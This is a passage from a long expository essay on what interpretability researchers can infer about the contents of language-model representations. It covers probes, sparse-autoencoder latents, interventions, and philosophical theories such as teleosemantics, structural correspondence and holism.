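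Smith accepts that the circles are evidence against the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which all features are independent and one-dimensional. He says one could still defend that version by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he calls a common move. For example, one could count the cosine and the sine as two separate contents, but the theory would then separate two numbers that the model needs together to identify the day.

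### A curve of line lengths, and variables of unequal size

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how a Claude model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers could describe its representation of this count as a position on a curve, or as a set of latents, each active over a certain range of counts.

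Suppose one latent is active for line lengths from 30 to 50 characters and another for lengths from 40 to 60. A line of 45 characters activates both. We could label them "about 40" and "about 50", but both represent the same quantity, the length of the line. The number of latents reflects how finely the dictionary divides the range of lengths, not how many different things are encoded. Whether one such division is the correct description of the vehicles, and what it means that larger dictionaries split latents further, are separate questions.

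A variable can account for more of a network's activity without mattering more to the task. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several variables with matched roles in the task. The networks learned the variables equally well, but variables that were simpler to compute, or that the networks had learned first, accounted for much more of the variation in the networks' activations.

With a made-up example, we can see how this is possible. Let e and d each be 1 or −1 at random, and let a layer store them along two directions u and v at right angles:

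h = 3e·u + d·v

The variance is 9 along u and 1 along v, so e accounts for 90 per cent of the variation and d for 10 per cent. But the sign of each projection gives the value of its variable without error, and if the next layer multiplies the projection onto v by 3, the two variables have the same influence on everything that follows. If we looked only at the direction in which the activations vary most, as researchers often do to plot them, we would see e and miss d.

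Olah similarly warns against dismissing a curve's small variations as noise just because the curve looks clean in the few dimensions where it varies most. He suspects that these small variations may sometimes be essential, because they can separate points that the network must distinguish.

### What activation strength measures

The same caution applies when a single latent or direction is more active for one input than for another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the activation measures how much of the content is present, but only for some contents.

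Furriness comes in degrees, so a larger projection on a direction for furriness may well correspond to a furrier animal. But nothing can be the Golden Gate Bridge to a greater or lesser degree, so a higher activation of the bridge latent can't be read the same way. For objects, and for properties that a thing either has or lacks, Beckmann and Queloz propose reading the activation as how strongly the input suggests the content, or how prominent it makes the content, for predicting the next token. A brief mention in a list of landmarks could produce a low activation and an essay about the bridge a high one, although both refer to the same bridge.

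How clearly a text refers to the bridge is different from how much of the text is about it. A text might mention the bridge clearly but only in passing, and a riddle might be entirely about the bridge yet leave the reader unsure of the answer. A single number can't record both, and to find out which one it tracks, we would need texts in which the two differ.

Engels and colleagues' circle illustrates how an encoding can change in strength without changing in value. When they plotted the days found by the SAE, the activations varied most in "intensity", which appeared as the radius of the circle. The angle gave the day, so a point further out is not a later day. Similarly, a disc in Othello-GPT belongs to one player or the other, so adding more of the "mine" vector can't make it more mine, though it may make the change to the model's predictions more reliable.

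Activation can also be a poor guide to quantities that do come in degrees. The activation of the neuron for squared distance quadruples when the distance doubles. In the toy network with five variables, the bias and interference also distorted the values. We can correct for such distortions only if we know how the network encodes the quantity, which requires already having some idea of what the quantity is.

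### What closeness between directions shows

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It has a simple interpretation in terms of vehicles. For vectors a and b of length 1, adding a to the activations changes the projection on b by

a · b

which is their cosine similarity. The number therefore measures how much writing one variable affects the reading of the other.

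This effect could help or harm the network. In the pentagon, the similarity of 0.31 between the directions for red and for curves is only interference. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues took the direction that the first layer's attention heads write when a square has been played on, and compared it with the direction that their probe reads for "empty". The average similarity over 60 squares was −0.86. They had expected a strongly negative number, because a square that has been played on can't be empty. The contents here are opposed, and the geometry lets the network use that opposition in one step.

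We can't tell from the numbers 0.31 and −0.86 which of the two cases applies. Nanda and colleagues knew how the two Othello vectors were related because they knew the rules of the game and which token stood for which square.

An orderly arrangement of probe vectors may not reflect anything the network has learned. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their probes had learned for the 64 squares and joined those of neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the result looked somewhat like the grid of the board, which might suggest that Othello-GPT represents which squares are next to each other. But the probes for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about Othello, gave a jumbled version of the same grid. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may come from correlations between neighbouring squares, which are present in the games regardless of the network. Only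 the difference between the plots for the trained and random networks can be evidence of anything learned in training.

Beckmann and Queloz observe that pictures of different cats produce nearby activation vectors, because they score highly on many of the same directions, such as those for fur and pointed ears. This closeness is between the network's states for different inputs, and it means that the network treats those inputs alike in many respects. The directions for fur and for pointed ears don't have to be close to each other and could even be at right angles.

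Distance between two encodings doesn't prove that their contents are dissimilar, either. Olah expects neighbouring points on a curve to be nearly parallel, but he also thinks a network may spread them out further than their contents would suggest, so that later layers can tell them apart. Monday and Tuesday are close in time, but storing them too close together could make it harder for a model to answer "Wednesday" to a question about Monday and "Thursday" to one about Tuesday.

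### When the format is evidence

There is still a good argument for inferring content from format. A network's later layers respond only to the numbers they receive, so if they respond to some aspect of the format in a particular way, that response limits what the vehicle could represent. Philosophers have proposed a similar condition for representation in language models, which Beckmann and Queloz cite. On this view, an internal state must help cause the relevant behaviour, and the network must use it in a way that explains why it succeeds at the task.

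An aspect of an encoding's format, such as an angle, a distance or a straight line, is evidence about what is encoded if changing that aspect changes the output of later layers, and if this sensitivity helps explain the network's success. We can test this by changing that aspect, keeping the others fixed as far as possible, and checking whether the output changes as we would expect if the proposed content were correct.

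Linear encodings deserve attention because a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a variable stored along a direction in one step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks develop linear representations. Othello-GPT encodes "mine" and "yours" in a form that later layers can use immediately, but those layers would need further computation to extract "black" and "white". Together with the interventions and the attention heads, this is good evidence that the encoded content is ownership.

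Othello-GPT meets the condition, although not all of its computation uses its board representation. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The network may have simpler methods for a nearly full board. But interventions on the board representation still worked in this part of the game, leaving 0.11 errors per position instead of 1.99, so the network was still using it.

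GPT-2's circles do not meet the condition for the calendar problems, since GPT-2 can't solve them. They may help with some other task, or they may be a by-product of how people write about days and months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the interventions show that later layers use the plane of the circle, and for Mistral there is evidence that they use the angle. It is less certain that they use the order of the days. Suppose a later layer had a separate rule for each of seven regions of the plane, so that any point near Monday's position led to "Wednesday" when the question was about two days later. Moving the state from one day's position to another's would then change the answer correctly, even if the days were in a random order. To show that the model uses the order, one would have to show that it rotates the circle by an angle that depends on the number of days, as some small networks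 trained on clock arithmetic do.

The line-break study comes closer to showing this. Anthropic researchers found attention heads that twist the curve for the character count to estimate how far the line is from its limit. This operation depends on where the points lie along the curve, so shuffling them would make it fail. The shape is therefore evidence that the latents represent positions in an ordered range rather than unrelated properties.

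The unequal variances that Lampinen and colleagues found do not meet the condition. Their networks computed the weakly encoded variables just as well as the strongly encoded ones, so a variable's share of the variance was a poor guide to its role in the computation. The arrangement of the pentagon does not meet the condition either, because the order of the variables around it made no difference to the task.

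Even when a network uses the format of an encoding, we learn only about the structure of the content. If Mistral does count forward through the days of the week by rotating the circle, its seven points must stand for things that repeat in a cycle of seven. The notes of a musical scale also repeat in a cycle of seven, so a network trained on scales could have the same circle and rotate it in the same way. Some philosophers hold that a match in structure is part of what gives a representation its content, but it can't be the only part if the same structure fits both days and notes.

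## What makes a direction represent one thing and not another

Suppose researchers find a direction in an image classifier that is active on nearly every photograph of a dog and on some photographs of foxes. Even if they know everything about the vehicle, including every weight, they could describe its content in two ways. They could say that the direction represents dogs and that the network is wrong about those foxes, or that it represents a dog-like shape, which those foxes do have, so the network has made no mistake. Which description is right determines whether they need to fix the network or only their label for the direction.

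Researchers can't determine what a direction represents by choosing the label that best fits its activations. "Dog-like shape" fits better than "dog", and "dog, or fox seen from the side in poor light" might fit better still. "Whatever activates this direction" fits best, but under that label no activation could count as a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content that fits best tends to be a list of alternatives joined by "or". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a horse that, in bad light, triggers the state usually caused by dogs. They also point out that the dog causes the state through a chain that includes the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. The state is correlated with every link, so we need a reason to say that it represents the dog and not the light.

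Philosophers have proposed several answers, and each implies a different measurement.

| What fixes the content | What to measure | When activity on a fox is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Causes in the input | Which inputs activate the direction | Only if something else picks out dogs as the right cause |
| Use by later computation | How the output changes after an intervention | If later layers treat the fox as a dog and the output is worse for it |
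| Function acquired in training | What training reinforced, and why | If training reinforced the direction for helping to recognise dogs |
| Structural correspondence | Whether success depends on relations between vehicles matching relations between things | If the fox's state is in a place that belongs to a dog |
| Relations to other representations | Which other vehicles are nearby or connected | If the direction's neighbours are those of "dog" and not of a shape |

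### How much information a direction carries

*Scaling Monosemanticity* and much later work label latents by the inputs that activate them. This practice is close to an old view of representation, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes. On this view, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The view also explains why a successful probe seems relevant to what a network represents.

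Mutual information measures how much:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, such as whether there is a dog, and h is the activation vector. H(Z) is our average uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations.

Imagine 100 photographs, of which 40 show dogs, 10 show foxes with a dog-like shape and 50 show neither. The direction is active on the dogs and the foxes. Before we check the direction, we have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog. If the direction is inactive, we know the photograph doesn't show a dog. If it is active, there is a one in five chance that the photograph shows a fox, which leaves 0.72 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, so the direction carries 0.61 bits of information about dogs. But it carries a full bit about dog-like shapes, since half of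 the photographs have one and the direction is active on exactly those. If we chose the content with the most information, we would again conclude that the direction represents "whatever activates this direction".

Carrying information about something also isn't enough to represent it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the dog carries as much information about the direction as the direction carries about the dog, but the dog doesn't represent the direction.

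The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion of information, on which a state carries the information that there is a dog only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that misrepresentation would then be impossible if representing something were the same as carrying information about it. Theories of this kind need something more, such as use or function, to explain how it could be an error for a fox to activate a state that represents dogs.

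### Three tests for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned philosophers' conditions for representation into tests that researchers can run. One of her examples is a version of BERT, an early language model, that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

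Harding divides the network at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the later layers turn that vector into an output. For her, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activation vectors that the layer produces over a task's inputs. A single vector is informative only because the layer could have produced others. The pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria, which Harding calls information, use and misrepresentation: the pattern carries information about Z, the system uses this information to perform its task, and an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z. Geiger and colleagues' three conditions, which the loop counter met, are much the same.

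She doesn't offer them as a complete theory, or as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, but as components that several theories share.

Researchers can test the information criterion by measuring a probe's average cross-entropy loss on inputs it has not seen. The expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains given the activations h. The mutual information between Z and h is therefore at least H(Z) minus the expected loss.

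Testing for use requires an intervention. If BERT uses information about parts of speech, removing some of that information should make its judgements worse. But nobody knows in advance how the later layers read parts of speech, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do it. She suggests considering only linear probes, and only the smallest ones that succeed, though she treats both restrictions as provisional. The intervention a has to make every successful probe g of this kind less certain:

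H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It also has to leave the information about every other property Y roughly as it was:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Harding calls this second requirement the control condition.

Finally, the output must get worse in a way that one would expect from losing Z. An anonymous referee gave Harding an example. Given "the man with the children", a model might assign a probability of 99 per cent to "is" as the next word and 1 per cent to "are". After an intervention that removes the information about whether the subject is singular, each should have about 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its predictions may be worse, but it still has the information that the subject is singular. Harding takes unexpected damage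 like this as a sign that the intervention changed some other property, here presumably tense.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activations to push the probes towards the true answer rather than make them uncertain, again leaving other properties alone. In the example, they would change the activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gave a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original vector had misrepresented the word. This differs from BERT having no representation of parts of speech, in which case there would be nothing to correct.

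Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a fox "dog", but labels it "fox" after we reduce the projection on our direction. The intervention improved the answer, so by Harding's test the direction misrepresented the fox as a dog. Now suppose a toymaker uses the same network to sort pictures by shape, and the correct answer for this picture is "dog-shaped". The same intervention now makes the answer worse, so there was no error. Only the standard of success differs between the two cases. Harding stipulates the task and leaves open where the right standard comes from.

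### Erasing more than the target

The control condition matters most for methods that remove information altogether. In iterative null-space projection, researchers train a linear probe to detect a property, then project the activation vectors to remove the information the probe uses. They train a new probe on the projected vectors and repeat the process until no linear probe can detect the property. If the model then performs worse, they might conclude that it was using the property.

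Harding gives two reasons for caution. First, the method removes only what linear probes can read, and its inventors showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. Second, and more seriously, the method isn't guaranteed to leave other properties alone. Removing one property's direction changes the projection on any other direction that is not at right angles to it, and superposition guarantees that some directions are not at right angles.

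The network that stores five variables in two dimensions shows how removing a direction can mislead. Suppose we want to know whether the network uses the variable for red to detect a dog's snout. We remove direction 1, which stands for red, and give the network a picture with a snout and nothing red in it. The removal lowers the output for snouts from 0.69 to 0.04 and raises the output for curves from 0 to 0.25. The variable for red was 0, so these changes are not evidence that the network relies on red to detect snouts. They occurred because the snout's arrow pointed partly away from the direction for red, and the projection removed that part of it.

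If the variable for snouts could also explain the damage (a confound), null-space projection can't distinguish its effect from that of the variable for red. Harding also calls the method too strong, because her test requires only that the probes become less certain, whereas null-space projection leaves them with no preference between the possible answers. A smaller change would usually disturb other properties less. She accepts that the method can still roughly indicate what a network uses.

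Her own suggestion is to build the control condition into the search for an intervention. Researchers would adjust the activation vector step by step to minimise

L = L_Z + Σ λ_Y L_Y

where L_Z measures how far the probe for Z is from the desired answer, L_Y measures how far the probe for another property Y has moved from its original answer, and λ_Y sets how much that property matters. In the five-variable network, even the best such intervention involves a compromise. The layer has only two numbers, so holding the projections on any two of the other directions fixed would fix both numbers and leave nothing to change. A layer with thousands of dimensions has more room.

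Interchange interventions also face the problem of content. If we replace the activation vector from a photograph of a fox with one from a photograph of a dog, we have to assume that the network represented the dog correctly and that it represented everything else about the two photographs in the same way.

The control condition can't separate "dog" from "dog-like shape" if the network has a single direction for both, because any change in the projection affects a probe for either. Harding recommends testing on inputs that have one of the correlated properties but not the other, such as foxes, which have a dog-like shape but aren't dogs. This at least shows which description better predicts the network's mistakes. Where we can't change one property without the other, she thinks it may be indeterminate which one the network represents. She acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain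 how contents become determinate.

### Whether a definition needs error

Yetman's definition is close to Harding's, but it has no criterion of misrepresentation. He uses "feature" for the content. On his account, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- R carries information about z.
- The system is able to exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt.
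- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

These conditions are together sufficient, and Yetman leaves open whether they are necessary. They don't refer to a single task because, he argues, having a map of Toronto should explain how someone can get from any part of the city to any other, not just from the station to one shopping centre.

Yetman drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion because he concludes that correct and incorrect representation don't explain success and failure by themselves. A driver with a perfect map will still get lost every time if she always holds the compass the wrong way round. If her map is right about the highways and wrong about every other street, she will do as well as anyone as long as she stays on the highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out criteria for when a language model has beliefs,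 also calls Harding's criterion redundant for its purposes.

The highway example shows that an error need not cause a failure. But the example still depends on the idea of error, since we can call the map wrong about the other streets only if it misrepresents them. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and says that it typically, though not always, makes the system perform worse.

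Without a notion of error, it is also harder to choose between rival contents. The direction that is active on dogs and some foxes carries information about both "dog" and "dog-like shape". Later layers can exploit both, and the direction might contribute to robust behaviour related to both. It could therefore meet Yetman's conditions for each content. We can use his definition to classify the direction as a representation and not merely a correlate, as he intended, but we may not be able to use it to determine which of the two contents the direction has.

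BERT is a real example of the same problem. Researchers tested whether it could judge if one sentence follows from another, and it often answered yes when the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "the lawyer thanked the judge" would imply "the judge thanked the lawyer". An internal state that produces these answers might represent that the second sentence follows from the first, in which case it makes many errors, or only that the second sentence reuses the first one's words, in which case it makes none. Yetman points out that the rule works on many common datasets and fails on others, so whether BERT's behaviour is robust depends on which cases we want to explain.

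Probes that seem to detect truth raise the same doubt. Yetman replies that a direction that tracks a correlate of a property still carries information about that property. He compares this to the visual cortex, where some neurons respond most directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss a probe just because something simpler explains its success, but it also shows that we have to look at how the model later uses the information.

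### What training reinforced

According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to, because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating dogs even when a fox activates it.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on the version in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea looks for the processes that stabilised a kind of behaviour, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. A frog snaps its tongue at small black flying things. Frogs have kept this habit because such things were usually flies, not because they were small and black. The frog therefore fails when it catches something small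 and black that isn't a fly. Williams adds "or nutritious objects" in brackets. History might not determine whether the frog represents flies or nutritious objects, since nearly every fly that its ancestors ate was also nutritious.

For our classifier, the relevant history is its training. Suppose the training photographs included foxes, and people labelled them as foxes. Each time the network answered "dog" to a fox, training changed the weights to make that answer less likely. If the direction is still active on some foxes, this is an error that training failed to remove. If the photographs included no foxes, it is less clear whether activity on a fox is an error. The labellers wrote "dog" because the animals were dogs, but they also recognised the dogs by their shape, and nothing in the training depended on the difference between being a dog and being shaped like one.

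Although biologists can't rerun evolution, researchers can retrain a network to test what shaped a direction. They could label the foxes as dogs in a second training run and compare the two networks. If both developed the same direction with the same activity on foxes, that would suggest the fox labels had little to do with how the direction arose. The networks trained on snouts and on wheels have identical weights, but on a teleosemantic theory their contents can still differ. A researcher would need the training data to find out what those contents are.

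Some philosophers consider this a weakness. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man. The copy behaves just as the man would, but it has no history, so classical teleosemantics implies that its states represent nothing. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this for the first moments of the copy's existence, and says that it would acquire contents as it learned from its surroundings. Functions can also come from design. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a replacement curve detector by hand, so it hadn't learned anything, but they gave it the job of detecting curves.

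Language models usually go through more than one kind of training, which complicates their functions. Pre-training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in existing text. Many models then learn from people's ratings of their answers. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that has only been pre-trained still succeeds when it completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because people still usually write that, but the same answer is now wrong for a model whose task is to give true answers.

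Williams argues that ratings for honesty and helpfulness give a model this second kind of task, because the raters choose answers for their meaning. If so, a direction's content could change during fine-tuning even if its angle and connections hardly changed. However, raters reward what they believe to be true. Raters who hadn't heard the news would have preferred "Warsaw" too, so one could also describe the model's task as agreeing with well-informed people. It is also unclear what function a state has when people use a model for something that neither kind of training covered. Harding raises this question about tasks a model picks up from examples in its prompt.

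### Matching a whole structure

A language model that has only processed text has never encountered Poland the way a frog encounters the flies it catches. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which messages usually follow which and eventually takes over one side of the conversation, but it has never seen the coconuts the islanders write about.

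Some philosophers reply that a set of states can represent a set of things, even without direct contact with them, by having the same pattern of relations, as the marks on a scale map do. In several language models, the arrangement of activation vectors for colour words somewhat matches the similarities between the colours, with turquoise nearer to blue than to orange. Other researchers found directions along which the activations for historical events are ordered by date.

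Williams warns that correspondences of this kind are very easy to find, so one has to show that the network exploits them. He breaks this into two questions. The first is whether later processing responds to the relations between the vehicles. If the neurons in someone's brain happened to differ in hue in the same pattern as something in their surroundings, the hues would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The second is whether the system succeeds because its states match this particular structure. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

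Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence on the first question. They studied language models answering questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models added a vector that turned the state for "Poland" into one that led to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the state for "China", the output moved towards "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the relation between the two states affected the output.

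Finding out which structure the states match is harder, because colour words occur in patterns that resemble the similarities between colours. A model could exploit a match with these patterns in text, and its match with the colours would be a side effect. Williams proposes changing the arrangement of a model's states to fit one structure better at the expense of the other. For capitals, one could use countries whose capital is not the city people mention most often with them, such as Australia (Sydney) or Nigeria (Lagos). If the model relies on actual capitals, moving its states towards the true pairs should help it more than moving them towards the common ones. Helping a pre-trained model means making its predictions of text more accurate, while helping a model whose task is to be truthful means making its answers truer.

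Chen and colleagues came close to running this experiment in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models and then moved the activations for a city away from its true location. The models became much worse at naming the country the city is in. Moving the activations towards the true location helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had only been through a form of pre-training, so he thinks the researchers should have measured whether the answers were probable rather than true. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the rival structure, which is the pattern of words that occur together.

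Structural correspondence does little to determine what a single direction represents when it is active on dogs and some foxes, because one "on" state and one "off" state can match almost anything. It can help when we consider many animals together. If the network placed each animal near its evolutionary relatives and used these distances to answer questions about the animals, a photograph of a fox that ended up among the dogs would be in the wrong place. If the network arranged the animals by shape instead, the same position could be correct.

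### Meaning from neighbours

One can also look for a vehicle's content solely in its relations to other representations. This is a form of holism, the view that expressions get their meaning partly from their relations to one another. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that holism is the picture of meaning built into language models, but does not claim that it is the correct theory of meaning.

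Models place words with similar meanings close together in a space. Fodor and his colleague Ernest Lepore objected to theories that explain meaning by this closeness, because two words might be close in one space and far apart in another, with no principled way to choose between the spaces. Grindrod replies that two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both, even if the spaces have different axes or numbers of dimensions. On this view, a word's neighbours belong to the content and the axes only to the vehicle.

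Grindrod argues that the parts of a word's activation vector need not be parts of the word's meaning. If an SAE can rebuild the vector for "king" from latents for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", that might suggest that the word's meaning is made up of those meanings. In Grindrod's analogy, we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Some strips will be identical, and we could use them to put together many different words, but they would not be parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, we can't infer that the latents are parts of the meaning from the fact that they are parts of the vector, because that would read the structure of the vehicle into the content.

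The latents don't look much like components of meaning either. Grindrod used Bricken and colleagues' SAE to examine the word "growing" in a passage from *Moby Dick* and found four noticeably active latents. The strongest was for forms of the word "grow", and another was for words ending in "-ing". When one latent already represents the word itself, the others add little to the word's core meaning. Grindrod therefore treats latents as units on the same level as words, with their own meanings and a place in the same network of neighbours.

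For the dog direction, this suggests looking at nearby directions. Neighbours for leashes, kennels and barking would favour "dog", whereas neighbours for pointed ears, wolves and four-legged toys would favour a shape. This evidence is useful and easy to collect, but directions can also be close because of interference. Relations inside the network also can't fully determine content if the networks trained on snouts and wheels have different contents, since their internal relations are identical. Harding notes that philosophers who base content on a state's role in a system tend to add something for this reason. Some add a causal link to the thing represented, and others count the state's relations to the outside world as part of its role.

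### Responding to a concept and producing it

Another of the four latents for "growing" shows that the causes and effects of a vehicle can suggest different contents. Judging by the text that activates it, this latent responds to actions and expressions of time in first-person writing, including words like "wanted" and "period". When it is active, the model gives a higher probability to "myself", "my" and "me". Bricken and colleagues labeled it "Words predicting me/myself/I", with a question mark.

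Many automatic labelling methods describe a latent using only the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) showed that such descriptions often fail to capture how the latent affects the output. The paper proposed describing a latent by the tokens that become more likely when researchers increase its activation, or by the tokens favoured when they apply the model's final layer directly to the latent's direction. These descriptions predicted the effects of steering better than input-based ones did, and descriptions that combined input and output evidence were the best overall.

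In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave each latent an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text, and an output score, for how clearly it affects what the model writes. Few latents scored highly on both. When they discarded the latents with low output scores, steering worked two to three times better and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. So the latent that is most active on texts about dogs may not be the best one for making a model write about dogs.

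The same difference can arise when researchers search for the direction of a chosen concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that collect activations on inputs related to the concept from methods that search for whatever makes the outputs score highly for it. Either kind of method could produce "the dog direction", but the first would find a direction that responds to dogs, and the second would find one that makes the model talk about them.

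A latent whose causes and effects differ may still have only one content. Dark clouds might put someone in a state that makes her pick up an umbrella. We could take the state to be about clouds, based on its causes, or about umbrellas, based on its effects, but the simplest explanation is that it represents that rain is coming. The latent for first-person writing might also have one content, that a word like "myself" is about to come. The verbs and expressions of time would be the evidence for this, and the higher probability of "myself" would be the consequence. The network may still use a latent with a low output score, since the latent might affect only intermediate steps.

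A strong effect on the output doesn't establish what a direction represents either. Grindrod notes that steering usually needs activations far above their normal level to have a noticeable effect. A latent's effect at ten times its usual strength may differ from its effect in the model's ordinary processing.

On Smith's view that meaning is use, a latent could still have two contents if different parts of the network used it for different purposes. It could also have one content that works as both a description and an instruction, like the variables in bubble sort. Philosophers call a state that describes, such as a thermostat's reading, thetic, and one that instructs, such as its setting, telic. Yetman limits his definition to thetic representations but notes that the distinction may apply to simple internal states as well as to beliefs and desires.

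To test whether the latent for "myself" is a prediction or an instruction, researchers could wait until it is active and the model is about to write "myself", then insert a different word and let the model continue. If the latent is a prediction about the text, its activity should drop after the insertion. If it is an instruction, its activity should persist and the model should use the first person some other way. In a model trained only to predict existing text, there may be no difference between the two, because the model's output is itself a prediction. A difference is more likely to appear after fine-tuning in which people reward the model for what it writes, since there is then no existing text to match.

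## Whether there is one correct set of vehicles

Asking whether a direction represents dogs or a dog-like shape assumes that the direction is a vehicle. But researchers usually get their directions from an SAE, and they get different ones if they use a larger dictionary or different random starting weights. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers doubt that the question "what in the network carries this content?" has a definite answer, although the distinction between vehicle and content seems to imply that it does.

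### Networks with different units

The doubt is older than language models. In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory called state-space semantics, in which concepts are regions of a network's activation space and are similar in meaning to the extent that their regions are close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that a position in activation space is a list of values for particular units, and different networks have different units. If one network has 40 units in a layer and another has 50, no position in the first is the same as any position in the second, so the theory would imply that the two networks can never represent the same thing.

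In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell responded by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained networks to classify colours, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden units. Within each network, they measured the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of colours. They checked whether colours that were far apart in one network were also far apart in another, and mostly found strong correlations.

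A made-up example shows how this can work for networks of different sizes:

| Colour | Activations of two units | Activations of three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Orange | 3, 0 | 3, 6, 6 |
| Blue | 0, 4 | 8, 4, −8 |

The distances from red to orange, red to blue and orange to blue are 3, 4 and 5 in the smaller network and 9, 12 and 15 in the larger one. The colours therefore form triangles of the same shape in both networks, even though no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

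This comparison measures how similar two whole arrangements are, but it doesn't identify which of their parts are vehicles. In 2007, Shea proposed that the vehicles are clusters of nearby points in activation space. The philosopher Mace quotes Shea's four requirements for grouping a network's states into vehicles in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. The grouping should capture how the network performs its task, abstract away from particular weights and patterns of activation, allow different networks trained on the same task to share vehicles, and help explain why a network gives correct answers for new inputs. Clusters can meet all four requirements. If the training pictures of red things all produce activations in one cluster, and later layers respond in the same way to the whole cluster, then the network will give the right answer for a new red picture whose activation lands there.

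But clusters work best for networks that sort each input into a single class. A layer that records five independent yes-or-no variables can produce 32 clusters, one for each combination, although five directions would describe it completely. Directions can also meet Shea's requirements, so we can't use those requirements to choose between clusters and directions.

### Latents that split

SAEs raise the problem in a new form, because researchers choose how many directions to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example of what researchers call splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits in base64 text, and one for base64 that encodes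 ordinary characters.

Perhaps the network represents all three of these things and the smaller SAE combined them. The larger SAE would then have revealed more specific contents, each with its own vehicle. Or perhaps the network has a single vehicle for base64, whose activity varies a little from text to text, and the larger SAE used its extra latents to divide up this variation. In that case, the network represents nothing more than we already thought.

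We would have to look at later layers to decide. Suppose we take a text that activates the latent for digits, switch that latent off, and activate the one for letters to the same degree. The network's predictions of the next character should change accordingly if it represents digits and letters separately, but hardly change if it has only a vehicle for base64.

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents between them. Sometimes adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, because the smaller SAE had missed that information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 had nothing similar and was much less accurate on texts containing the phrase. Other times the reconstruction got worse, because the combined SAE now covered the same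 information twice. Removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE fixed this. So a larger SAE captures some new information and also divides up the information the smaller one already captured in a different way.

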